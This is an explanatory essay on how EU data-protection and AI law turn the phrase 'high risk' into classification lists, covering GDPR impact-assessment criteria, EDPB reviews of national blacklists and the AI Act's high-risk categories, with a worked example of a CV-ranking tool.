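# How regulators turn vague risk thresholds into workable classification lists

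## Why "high risk" needs a list, in data protection and in AI law

Two European Union laws make an organisation's duties depend on whether its plans count as "high risk". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs the handling of information about identifiable people and requires a written assessment before any high-risk handling starts. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. It places many technical and organisational duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, and separate duties on the makers of the most capable AI models, those with "systemic risk".

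An employer or a software company can learn little about its own case from either phrase, so legislators and regulators have turned to lists. National data-protection regulators publish the kinds of data handling that need an assessment, and an annex to the AI Act names the uses of AI that count as high-risk. A list settles most cases with little effort but misclassifies some, and much of the surrounding law exists to correct those errors.

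### The impact assessment under the GDPR

Under Article 35(1) of the European Union's GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it begins any type of processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and processing covers almost anything done with that data, from collecting it to deleting it. The controller must take account of the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the article specifically mentions new technologies. One DPIA may cover several similar operations with similar risks, so a company that runs the same recruitment software in ten offices can assess them together.

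The GDPR does not define "high risk". The United Kingdom kept the same wording in its national law, and its data-protection regulator, the ICO, tells controllers in *When do we need to do a DPIA* to consider both how likely harm is and how severe it would be. But the purpose of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is to weigh likelihood and severity, so a controller has to do a rough version of the assessment to find out whether it must do the full one. A controller that does the rough version carelessly or optimistically may wrongly skip the full assessment, and the GDPR does not require it to tell anyone.

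Article 35(3) spares controllers the estimate in three cases, where a DPIA is always mandatory:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, where decisions with legal or similarly significant effects rest on the evaluation;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, or of data on criminal convictions and offences;
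- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area, for example by a camera network in a shopping district.

These cases are only examples of what meets the general test, and some of their wording is also vague. The GDPR gives no number for "large scale", and lawyers can argue at length about which decisions affect a person "significantly".

The supervisory authorities, the national data-protection regulators, therefore do part of this work. Under Article 35(4), each must publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA, commonly called the blacklist. Under Article 35(5), it may also publish a whitelist of processing that needs none. Authorities send both lists to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU institutions. If a list covers processing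 with a cross-border element, such as offering goods or tracking people's behaviour in several member states, the authority must obtain the EDPB's opinion before adopting it.

Once a controller knows it must carry out a DPIA, the content is fairly clear. Article 35(7) requires at least a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to the people concerned, and the measures planned against those risks. The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and "where appropriate" the views of the people whose data it will use. It must also carry out a review at least when the risk changes. Processing based on a specific law is exempt if the legislature already carried out a DPIA when it passed that law.

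A finished DPIA normally stays in the controller's files. Under Article 36, however, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before processing begins if the DPIA shows that the processing would be high-risk without measures to reduce the risk. Read literally, this requirement, called prior consultation, would cover nearly every DPIA, but regulators have read it as covering only cases where the risk stays high despite the controller's measures. If the authority expects an infringement, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and can pause that period while it waits for information. It can also use its ordinary powers, which include stopping the processing.

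The GDPR caps fines for breaches of these articles at €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A higher tier of up to €20 million or 4% applies to breaches of the basic principles, such as processing without a legal basis, and to defying an authority's order. A company with a turnover of €2 billion thus risks a fine of up to €40 million for failing to carry out a required DPIA, and up to €80 million if it continues the processing after the authority has ordered it to stop.

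### Two labels in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, much as the ICO reads the GDPR. But the Act places its duties on different actors. Most fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, adds in its table of definitions that the provider need not charge for it. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities is a deployer and has fewer duties. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products already on sale, supervise most systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and some systems built on them.

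The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is that the system is a safety component of a product covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The second is that its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, although a filter lets providers treat some listed systems as not high-risk.

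The label "systemic risk" applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie many products. The law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then address large-scale harms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says these include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The label applies however a particular customer uses the model, whereas a system falls within Annex III depending on its intended use.

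*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the following sequence.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibited practices |
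| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement over those models, and transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

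The high-risk duties for Annex III were originally due on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them mainly because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and because member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, and published a first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The AI Act's classification rules have therefore had very little use in practice.

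The postponement also increases the number of systems that may be exempt from the high-risk duties for years. Under the amended Article 111(2), the duties do not apply to a type of system already on the market before the new dates unless its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit went on sale. A provider that launches a recruitment product in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged product to new private customers in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

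Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note, gives the maximum fine as the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

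### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose that a supplier sells an employer a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool compares each CV with the job description and with data on past hiring, then gives the recruiter a score, a shortlist of the top five and a label such as "high fit" or "low fit". The recruiter may overrule the tool, but starts from its ranking. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples, classes this kind of tool as high-risk even though recruiters keep their discretion, because its scores are a primary input to the decision and could, for instance, push down candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. The relevant entry, point 4(a) of Annex III in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems meant to analyse and filter job applications. Under the AI Act, the supplier is the provider, which classifies the system, and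 the employer is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller, which classifies the processing, while a supplier that merely hosts the tool and handles applications on the employer's instructions is a processor and has no duty to do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The supplier may know little about how recruiters use the scores, and the employer may know little about how the tool produces them.

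### What a list costs and what it gets wrong

Legal theorists call a broad phrase such as "likely to result in a high risk" a standard, and a precise command such as a speed limit a rule. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis that is a common starting point, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a regulator or court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when judging what somebody did. Rules typically take more work to create, but standards tend to take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the authority that later judges them.

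Whether a list is worth its extra cost depends on how many organisations would use it. Let R be what an authority spends on drawing up the list, beyond the cost of enacting the general phrase. Let S be what one organisation spends on working out what the phrase means for its own project, and L what it spends on looking the project up in the list. With n organisations, the list is cheaper overall when R + nL < nS, that is, when n > R / (S − L). If the list costs €500,000, legal advice €2,000 and a look-up €200 (invented figures), the list pays for itself from the 278th organisation onwards. An entry therefore makes sense for software that screens job applicants, because very many employers use it and would otherwise each buy the same legal advice, but not for a one-off medical study with an unusual data set.

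The choice between a list and a standard also determines who pays. The authority bears most of the cost of a list, once. Under a standard, each controller bears its own costs, and a small firm may need much the same advice as a large one. A standard does make use of controllers' knowledge of their own processing, which is far better than any regulator's, but it also leaves the decision to the party that saves money by concluding that no DPIA is needed.

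Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. This matters especially for DPIAs, which are useful mainly before the processing starts. A ruling two years later that the employer should have assessed its ranking tool does little for the applicants the tool has already ranked low.

The wording of a list never matches the risk exactly, so it covers too much in some places and too little in others. Software that only schedules interviews is used in recruitment but has no influence on who gets the job, and the European Commission needs the filter to take it out of the high-risk class. Point 4(a) does not cover a tool that candidates use to rank vacancies for themselves, although the Commission accepts that it may indirectly affect who gets a position. The GDPR's fixed cases have similar gaps. The third case does not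 cover cameras that watch warehouse staff all day, because a warehouse is not a publicly accessible area.

Much of this misfit comes from the list's brevity rather than from the decision to write the law in advance. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates that decision from the question of how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of conduct. A longer list, with conditions and exceptions, fits better, but it takes more work to write and read, until looking up a use takes nearly as much work as the legal opinion the list was meant to replace. Detail does not help with uses that nobody had thought of when the list was drafted. Regulators can handle those only by revising the list and keeping a general test in reserve.

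The GDPR and the AI Act differ most in whether a general test applies to unlisted cases. The GDPR's lists supplement the general test in Article 35(1), so a controller whose processing appears on no blacklist must still assess whether it is likely to be high-risk. The AI Act has no such test for unlisted AI systems. A harmful use that falls outside both Annex III and the product laws is not high-risk until somebody amends the list, which the European Commission (2025) must review every year. The Act does have an open-ended test in its filter, but that test can only remove systems from the high-risk category. An employer with an unlisted tool can therefore be fairly sure of its position under the AI Act but must still assess the risk itself under the GDPR.

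## How nine criteria replaced one phrase

The GDPR's general test covers every plan that no list mentions, so controllers need a way to apply it without doing a full risk assessment. The Article 29 Working Party offered one the year before the law took effect, in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), which lawyers usually cite as WP248. The Working Party was the advisory body of the national data-protection regulators until May 2018, when the EDPB replaced it and endorsed its guidelines.

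The regulators split "likely to result in a high risk" into nine features that a processing operation either has or lacks. As a rule of thumb, a controller that finds two of them should carry out a DPIA. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that wrote them also impose the fines. Those authorities later based their national blacklists on the same criteria.

### The nine criteria

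| Criterion | What it covers | An example from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation or scoring | Profiling and predicting, especially about work performance, finances, health, preferences, behaviour or movements | A company sells genetic tests and predicts its customers' disease risks |
| 2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effect | Processing that aims at decisions about people and may, for instance, exclude them or discriminate against them | An institution creates a national credit-rating or fraud database |
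| 3. Systematic monitoring | Observing, monitoring or controlling people, including through networks | Cameras watch driving behaviour on highways and read number plates |
| 4. Sensitive or highly personal data | Health, religion, political opinions and similar data, criminal records, and also location, financial data, emails or diaries | A general hospital keeps its patients' medical records |
| 5. Large scale | Judged by the number of people, the volume and range of data, the duration and the geographical extent | An online magazine sends a daily digest to its mailing list |
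| 6. Matching or combining datasets | For example, data from different controllers or purposes, joined in a way people would not reasonably expect | A company gathers public social media data to build profiles |
| 7. Vulnerable people | People who cannot easily consent or object because the controller has more power, such as children, employees, patients and asylum seekers | An employer monitors its staff's workstations and internet use |
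| 8. Innovative use or new solutions | Technology that is new by the current state of knowledge, with consequences that may be unknown | A building combines fingerprint and face recognition at its entrance |
| 9. Preventing people from exercising a right or using a service or contract | Processing that aims at allowing, changing or refusing access to a service or entry into a contract | A bank checks customers against a credit reference database before offering a loan |

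Some of these definitions are broader than their names suggest. The Working Party counts monitoring as "systematic" if it is pre-arranged, organised or methodical, or if it forms part of a plan or strategy, which leaves out little except casual observation. Criterion 4 covers the GDPR's special categories of data and anything else that people would commonly regard as sensitive. For criterion 5, the Working Party named four factors but set no numerical threshold.

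Each of the three cases in which Article 35(3) always requires a DPIA combines two of the criteria. Extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions combines criteria 1 and 2, large-scale use of sensitive data combines 4 and 5, and large-scale monitoring of public areas combines 3 and 5. The Working Party in effect split these cases into their parts, added features from the GDPR's recitals, and treated any two of the resulting criteria as a sign that a DPIA is needed. This closes some of the gaps in the statutory cases. For example, the warehouse cameras that fall outside the third case meet criteria 3 and 7, and the guidelines list systematic monitoring of employees as an example of processing that needs a DPIA.

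### Two criteria, with exceptions both ways

The Working Party said the rule of thumb applies in "most cases". It added that the more criteria a project meets, the more likely it is to need a DPIA, "regardless of the measures which the controller envisages to adopt". An employer therefore cannot discount a criterion by promising encryption or strict access rules. Those measures belong in the DPIA itself. If it remains unclear whether a DPIA is needed, the Working Party advises carrying one out.

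Processing that meets only one criterion can still need a DPIA. The guidelines contain no worked example of this, although they suggest that national authorities might consider listing any processing of biometric data or of children's data. Two of the examples that meet a single criterion do not need a DPIA. One is the magazine's mailing list (large scale), and the other is an online shop that shows adverts for vintage car parts based on what a visitor has viewed there (evaluation).

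Two criteria can also be too few. An individual doctor's patient files contain sensitive data about vulnerable people, but the Working Party says they need no DPIA, because a GDPR recital exempts processing by a single doctor, other health professional or lawyer. A hospital information system meets the same two criteria plus large scale, and does need one. Small scale decides the doctor's case, but an employer of any size that monitors its staff needs a DPIA on two criteria alone. Whether two criteria are enough therefore depends on which two they are and whether the GDPR already addresses the case.

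### Writing down a decision not to assess

A controller may conclude that its project is not high-risk even though it meets the criteria, but the Working Party then expects it to "justify and document the reasons for not carrying out a DPIA" and to record the views of its data protection officer. This expectation follows from the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, and is not stated in Article 35.

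On a literal reading, a firm with twelve staff meets two of the criteria every time it pays wages, because employees count as vulnerable and financial data count as highly personal if a thief could use them for payment fraud. A sensible note would name both criteria, explain why the risk is low (few people, a routine purpose, access limited to one bookkeeper) and include the view of the data protection officer, if the firm has one. The firm keeps the note on file in case the supervisory authority asks for it.

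A weakness of this arrangement is that the controller owes this justification only when it accepts that its processing matches the criteria. A firm that reads the criteria narrowly and counts only one must still consider whether a high risk is likely, but it does not have to justify skipping the DPIA. Careless counting therefore leaves the authority with no DPIA and little record of why the firm did not carry one out.

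The number of criteria a project meets can also change. It may rise when the controller combines the project's data with another dataset or when a group of people becomes more exposed to discrimination, and it may fall if, for example, people take over decisions that software used to make. Controllers therefore have to repeat the count when the processing or its context changes.

### Scoring the CV-ranking tool

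The tool from the previous section scores applicants partly against data on past hiring and shortlists five. Its classification under the AI Act depends on a separate list and does not affect how many criteria it meets here. The table compares the answers of two readers, one who resolves every doubt against requiring a DPIA and the other in favour.

| Criterion | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
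| Evaluation or scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decisions | No: a recruiter decides | Yes: the recruiter seldom looks below the top five |
| Systematic monitoring | No | No |
| Sensitive data | No: the employer does not ask for any | Yes: some CVs reveal a disability, a religion or a trade union post |
| Large scale | No: a few hundred applicants | Yes: thousands of applicants in several countries |
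| Matching datasets | No: applicants expect a comparison with the job description | Yes: they do not expect a comparison with past hires |
| Vulnerable people | No: applicants are not employees and can apply elsewhere | Yes: an applicant who objects may lose the job |
| Innovative use | No: many firms sell such tools | Yes: it is new to this employer and its effects are unclear |
| Access to a service or contract | No: the ranking only advises | Yes: it influences who gets an employment contract |
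| **Total** | **1** | **8** |

Only two answers are beyond reasonable dispute. The tool scores people, and it does not monitor them, because applicants send in their own CVs. The second answer would change if the supplier added a feature that followed candidates' public social media accounts.

"Large scale" depends partly on facts and partly on interpretation of the four factors. A retailer with 30,000 applications a year across six countries easily meets the criterion. A local firm with 300 probably does not. But the guidelines also allow a controller to measure the number of people as a proportion of the relevant population, and 300 applicants may be most of the qualified welders in a region. It is also unclear how to count the past hiring data, which may cover far more people over many years. The supplier may rank millions of CVs across all its customers, but each employer is a separate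 controller and assesses its own processing.

The Working Party lists employees as vulnerable but does not mention job applicants. It also includes any case with an identifiable imbalance between the person and the controller. An employer receives CVs both from senior engineers with three offers, who can refuse to have software screen their CV, and from people applying for warehouse work after a year of unemployment, who cannot. The broader reading, which treats applicants as vulnerable, is better here because the criterion exists to protect people who cannot easily object, and most applicants cannot.

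Whether CV-ranking software is "innovative" is harder to decide, and the answer may depend on the year. The GDPR ties novelty to the state of technological knowledge, and such software was much less familiar in 2017 than it is in 2026. On that view, the tool stops meeting the criterion once it becomes common, even if it treats applicants no better. But the Working Party's stated worry was that the consequences of a new technology may be unknown, and that worry still applies to an employer that cannot tell why one candidate scored higher than another. The criterion also covers new organisational solutions, so an employer that has always read CVs by hand may meet it by adopting old software.

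Two more criteria involve the recruiter's role. Article 35(3) covers decisions "based" on automated evaluation, even if software does not make them alone. If recruiters mostly invite people from the top five, the ranking has largely determined the outcome for everyone below. The ninth criterion includes processing that aims to allow or refuse entry into a contract, which describes selecting job applicants quite well, whoever makes the final choice.

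By a fair count, a medium-sized employer thus meets at least four criteria: scoring, automated decisions, vulnerable people and access to a contract. A large employer would also meet the scale criterion. To escape the rule of thumb, a controller must resolve all seven doubtful points in its own favour, and it would still face the first statutory case, which makes counting unnecessary. An employer that has trouble answering can ask the supplier. The guidelines allow a product's maker to prepare a DPIA that informs its customers' own, but the employer remains responsible for assessing its particular use.

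### 502 combinations out of 512

Nine yes-or-no answers can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. One combination contains no criterion and nine contain exactly one, so the other 502, or 98%, contain at least two. Raising the threshold to three would exclude only the 36 combinations with exactly two criteria and leave 466, or 91%. The threshold therefore has little effect on how cases are classified, which depends mostly on earlier judgments, such as whether a few hundred applicants are "large scale" or whether a jobseeker is "vulnerable".

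Real projects are not spread evenly over the 512 combinations. Very many are newsletters, customer accounts and appointment books that meet one criterion or none, while combinations of seven or eight are rare. A simple model gives a better sense of the effect. Suppose that a project meets each criterion with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it meets at least two is then

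1 − (1 − p)⁹ − 9p(1 − p)⁸.

If a reader says yes to each criterion for 10% of projects, and the criteria are independent, about 23% of projects reach the threshold. If the reader says yes for 20%, about 56% do, so doubling the rate of yes answers sends about two and a half times as many projects to assessment. These probabilities are invented and the real criteria are far from independent, but a reader who says yes more often will still send more projects.

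The regulators' own scoring changed too. The first version of the guidelines, from April 2017, had ten criteria, including the transfer of data outside the EU, which was later dropped. In that version, the Working Party scored the hospital on two criteria and the magazine's mailing list on none. In the final version, from October, it also counted "large scale" for both examples, which brought the hospital to three and the mailing list to one. Neither example crossed the threshold as a result, but the change shows that the people who wrote the criteria could read them differently within six months, even in examples they had chosen for clarity.

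### What critics say the count leaves out

The nine criteria gave controllers something to check, but they did not define high risk. Two years later, Demetzou's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2019) called it an "unclarified concept". Demetzou's *GDPR and the Concept of Risk* (2019) examines the GDPR's own provisions to establish its meaning, and stresses that complex, partly autonomous technologies change how risk should be understood. The problem outlasted the first wave of guidance. Radboud University's *Risk to a Right under the GDPR* (2026) announces Demetzou's doctoral defence in March 2026, on the risk of violating the right to data protection.

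One defect of the guidelines is that their criteria overlap. The Working Party uses a bank that checks its customers against a credit reference database to illustrate both criterion 1 and criterion 9, and its example of a national credit database meets criteria 1, 2, 4 and 9. Scoring people, deciding about them and refusing them a contract are often the same event, so a single source of harm may meet three criteria. The defence is that this tilts the test towards decisions that shut people out of loans and jobs, where a missed assessment would hurt most. But this weighting is accidental, since nobody chose how many times each harm should count.

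The criteria also carry no weights. An employer that logs when its twenty staff pass the office door meets two criteria, monitoring and vulnerable people. So does one that records every keystroke, and the rule of thumb treats them alike. Weights would need evidence about which kinds of processing harm people and how badly, and regulators had little of it in 2017. Böröcz (2016), in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data*, had counted the DPIA among the earliest uses of risk assessment in data-protection law. When the count gives an absurd result, the guidelines allow a written exception, so the first employer can explain why its door logs are harmless. That works for an organisation with a competent data protection officer, but less well for a small firm that does not know it may depart from the count.

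The most serious objection to the nine criteria is that none directly addresses likelihood or severity. The Working Party defines a risk as an event and its consequences, "estimated in terms of severity and likelihood", and the ICO uses the same two measures. Sensitive data and vulnerable people give some indication of severity, and scale gives some indication of how many people a failure would reach, but a controller can count the criteria without asking what might go wrong. Nwankwo (2021), in *Towards a Transparent and Systematic Approach to Conducting Risk Assessment*, a dissertation on Article 35, finds that most of the regulators' guidance on the full DPIA also lacks clear criteria for analysing likelihood and severity. Nwankwo proposes mapping the steps of ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, onto the GDPR's requirements.

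There is a good reason to leave likelihood and severity out of the criteria, at least for the threshold. Nwankwo describes Article 35 as a process with two tiers, a preliminary assessment and then a full one. If the preliminary step required proper estimates of likelihood and severity, it would repeat most of the full DPIA, and the criteria were meant to avoid that circularity. It would also let an optimistic controller argue that harm is unlikely because its safeguards are good. An outsider can check features such as "employees" or "health data" more easily than a probability. Because the test selects projects by type, however, it will always include some harmless ones.

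### How people apply the criteria

No published study seems to have tested how much judgement the criteria leave to the reader by comparing several controllers' scores for the same project. The nearest evidence comes from *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten, 2023), which reports on focus groups held with privacy professionals in January 2018, four months before the GDPR applied, and again in November 2019. How to identify high-risk projects was a new theme in the second round. Participants knew of the regulators' list and also used their own rules, such as that risk rises with the number of people handling the data, but they did not find the analysis easy. They found likelihood harder to judge than impact, and one data protection officer said the whole exercise was still "an educated guess".

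The second round was a discussion among only ten people, without test cases, so it can't show how often they would agree. It does give some support for leaving likelihood out of the first step, because professionals could not estimate it with confidence. Zarrabi and colleagues also give the number of criteria as ten, which is the figure from the superseded April version.

Even the threshold of two, the simplest part of the guidelines, has been stated in different ways. Schlehahn (2019), writing to a technical mailing list from the address of a German data-protection authority, summarised it as "one or several" criteria, which would cover 511 of the 512 possible combinations. *Data Protection Impact Assessment for the Corona App* (2021) presents "at least two" as agreed by the authorities and omits the words "in most cases". Utrecht University's *What are high-risk operations?*, a handbook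 page for researchers, sets the threshold at two or more of the European criteria or a single item from the Dutch authority's list. A research group could therefore get a different answer depending on which handbook it used.

The EDPB has not revised the criteria since. In March 2026 it adopted a form for controllers to record their assessments, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), and according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026) it invited comments until 9 June. The nine criteria appear there as tick-boxes under the reasons for carrying out a DPIA. The accompanying EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) refers readers to the 2017 guidelines for those reasons and says they may tick more than one box. The boxes appear without the two-criteria rule, under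 a heading which states that a DPIA is "likely to be required", so one tick looks like enough.

The form also shortens the guidelines' wording, omitting some phrases that decided close cases. The box for vulnerable people still mentions the imbalance of power but no longer names employees or children. The box for combined datasets no longer refers to what people would reasonably expect, so it covers almost any merger of two files. The ninth box no longer mentions processing that aims to allow or refuse entry into a contract, the wording that most clearly covers the CV-ranking tool. An employer using only the form may well score the tool differently from one that also consults the guidelines.

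## What the national lists said and what the EDPB's review changed

Each controller counts for itself how many of the nine criteria its processing meets, and one that wants a low total can often reach it. A national blacklist removes some of that freedom. The French authority's list, for example, includes constant monitoring of staff, so a French employer that plans such monitoring must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) whatever its own count. Processing on a whitelist is exempt from the DPIA.

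Because each authority writes its own lists, a company using one customer database in ten countries could need an impact assessment in some of them and not in others. The GDPR therefore requires authorities to send the EDPB their drafts before adopting them. In 2018 and 2019 the EDPB reviewed the blacklists of nearly every country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Its opinions led authorities to tie their lists to the nine criteria and remove some unusual entries, but the published lists still differ a lot.

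### From draft to published list

The review starts once the EDPB's chair and the national authority agree that the file is complete. The EDPB then has eight weeks to adopt an opinion by simple majority, and its chair can add six more if the subject is complex. The authority must take "utmost account" of the opinion. It has two weeks to say whether it will amend or keep its draft, and it must give reasons for anything it refuses to change. SCL's *When to Conduct DPIAs?* (2018), lawyer W Kuan Hon's survey of the first opinions, adds that a refusal opens the dispute procedure of Article 65, in which the EDPB can issue a binding decision.

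In the first round, 22 authorities submitted draft lists covering about 260 types of processing. The EDPB examined them together and adopted its opinions on 25 September 2018. That was close to its deadline, as Estonia's file had been complete since 20 June. Privacy World's *EDPB tries to sort out the DPIA disaccord* (2018) gives the publication date as 3 October. The EDPB's *Opinion 6/2019 on the draft list of the competent supervisory authority* (2019), which dealt with Spain in March, records that four more authorities received opinions in December 2018 and two in January 2019. Cyprus followed, and its file was complete in April, according to Mondaq's *Processing Activities Subject To A Data Protection Impact Assessment*.

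The EDPB reviewed only entries on processing that could affect people or data flows in several member states. It left out local processing, law enforcement (which the GDPR does not cover) and entries that rested on national legislation. Authorities could keep any entry the EDPB did not comment on, so an entry that stayed on a list may not have been reviewed. The EDPB said its aim was a "consistent core" of processing for which every authority would require a DPIA, not a single EU list, though the idea of a single list returned years later.

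### What every list had to contain

Most of the first 22 opinions contain the same two requests. By SCL's count, the EDPB asked 21 authorities, all except the Dutch, to add or clarify a statement that their list is based on the Working Party's 2017 guidelines and complements them. It asked 15 to state that their list is not exhaustive, since the general test in Article 35(1) prevails over any list. Poland also had to make clear that in most cases a DPIA is needed only when processing meets at least two criteria.

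The EDPB suggested, but did not require, that authorities name the criteria behind each entry, and the French authority, the CNIL, did so. Global Security Mag's *What is behind CNIL release on PIA eligible data processing activities?* reproduces some of the CNIL's entries. "Establishing profiles of individuals for HR management purposes" has the labels evaluation or scoring and vulnerable data subjects, and whistleblowing systems have those two plus sensitive data. From these labels, a reader can see why the regulator chose an entry and apply the same reasoning to similar projects that are not on the list.

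The small "core" centred on biometric data used to identify a person (such as a fingerprint or face scan), genetic data and, in several opinions, location data. In each case the EDPB wanted a DPIA only "in conjunction with at least one other criterion". SCL reports that the EDPB asked Estonia, Germany, Latvia and Poland to add biometric data to their lists, and required ten others, including France, Ireland and the United Kingdom, to apply the second-criterion condition.

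Because of this condition, the core adds less than it seems to. All three kinds of data already meet the fourth of the nine criteria, on sensitive or highly personal data, so any second criterion brings the total to two, the usual threshold. The entries do make the requirement firmer. The guidelines say that two criteria call for a DPIA "in most cases", whereas the EDPB's *Opinion 7/2018 on the draft list of the competent supervisory authority* (2018), on the Greek draft, says without qualification that genetic data plus another criterion requires one. A company whose six employees clock in by fingerprint therefore needs a DPIA, because employees count as vulnerable, which is a second criterion. A small private club that admits adult members by fingerprint may not need one if no other criterion applies.

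The EDPB reviewed Spain's draft six months after the first round and asked for only two changes, the addition of biometric data and of genetic data. By then, the Spanish authority had 22 published opinions to work from.

By SCL's count, 17 of the 22 opinions discussed employee monitoring. Estonia's draft list already required a DPIA for it. The EDPB's *Opinia 6/2018 w sprawie projektu wykazu sporządzonego przez właściwy estoński organ nadzorczy* (2018), the Polish-language version of its opinion on that draft, only recommended that the entry mention the two criteria that such monitoring meets, systematic monitoring and vulnerable people. The EDPB made the same recommendation to the Czech authority. Both authorities could go on requiring a DPIA, so SCL overstates the opinions when it says that the EDPB "disagreed" with lists that specifically required one for monitoring staff.

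### What the EDPB struck out

Other drafts treated a legal or organisational circumstance as a sign of high risk, and the EDPB would not accept this. According to SCL, it objected to entries that required a DPIA simply because:

- two or more organisations were joint controllers (Austria and Bulgaria);
- the controller relied on a particular legal basis (Bulgaria and Italy);
- the controller reused data for a new purpose (Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia);
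- data went abroad (the Czech Republic and Latvia).

The Czech draft included international transfers, which the Working Party had dropped from its own criteria. In *Opinia 4/2018 w sprawie projektu wykazu sporządzonego przez właściwy czeski organ nadzorczy* (2018), again in the Polish version, the EDPB ruled them out as a trigger, alone or in combination with another criterion. That is stricter than its treatment of genetic data, which counts towards a total. The EDPB gave no reason. A plausible one is that the GDPR has separate rules for transfers, although a controller that sends patient records to a country with weak legal protection might well think the destination relevant to the risk.

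The Czech draft also required a DPIA for the first use of an innovative technology in the Czech Republic. The EDPB asked the Czech authority to remove the words "first use" because a first use does not necessarily bring a high risk. Under the draft, a Prague hospital installing a system already familiar in Vienna would have needed a DPIA, while the second Czech hospital to install it would not have met that entry. Six other authorities, including the British one, had to accept that innovative technology alone is not enough to require a DPIA.

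Latvia's draft referred to "significant" risk, and the EDPB had the word removed because it added nothing to "high" risk. Its advice to Greece on implants was less clear. The body of the opinion said that processing health data with the aid of an implant always needs a DPIA, and that processing other data this way does not need one "in every instance". In the conclusions, the EDPB told the authority to write that only processing health data this way needs one. A company that offers employees a chip under the skin to open office doors might therefore need a DPIA under the first passage but not under the second, and would have to count the criteria itself to settle the question.

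Authorities kept some criteria beyond the Working Party's nine, as long as a second criterion also applied. They could list data collected by third parties, research without consent, cases where the controller may lawfully not inform people and, in Bulgaria, the migration of data between systems. SCL points out that the opinions do not settle whether the second criterion must be one of the nine or may come from the national list. This matters when a Bulgarian firm moves purchased customer data to a new system, because the processing meets two national criteria but possibly only one of the nine, or none.

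### Figures for "large scale"

The draft lists of three countries, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Greece, defined "large scale" in figures, and the EDPB told all three authorities to delete the figures. Each time, the EDPB considered the factors already named in the guidelines on DPIAs and on data protection officers, such as the number of people, to be "sufficient". It did not repeat the figures in its opinions or discuss whether they were too high or too low.

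That explanation is thin, because the factors are what controllers find hard to apply. There are better arguments for the deletion. If every authority had set the line at 10,000 people (an invented figure), it would have equalled about 0.7% of Estonia's population but less than 0.1% of the Czech Republic's. A set of 9,000 psychiatric files would not have counted as large-scale, while a list of 11,000 newsletter addresses would. If each country had chosen its own number, the same database could have been large-scale in Tallinn and not in Prague, and the EDPB was there to prevent that kind of inconsistency.

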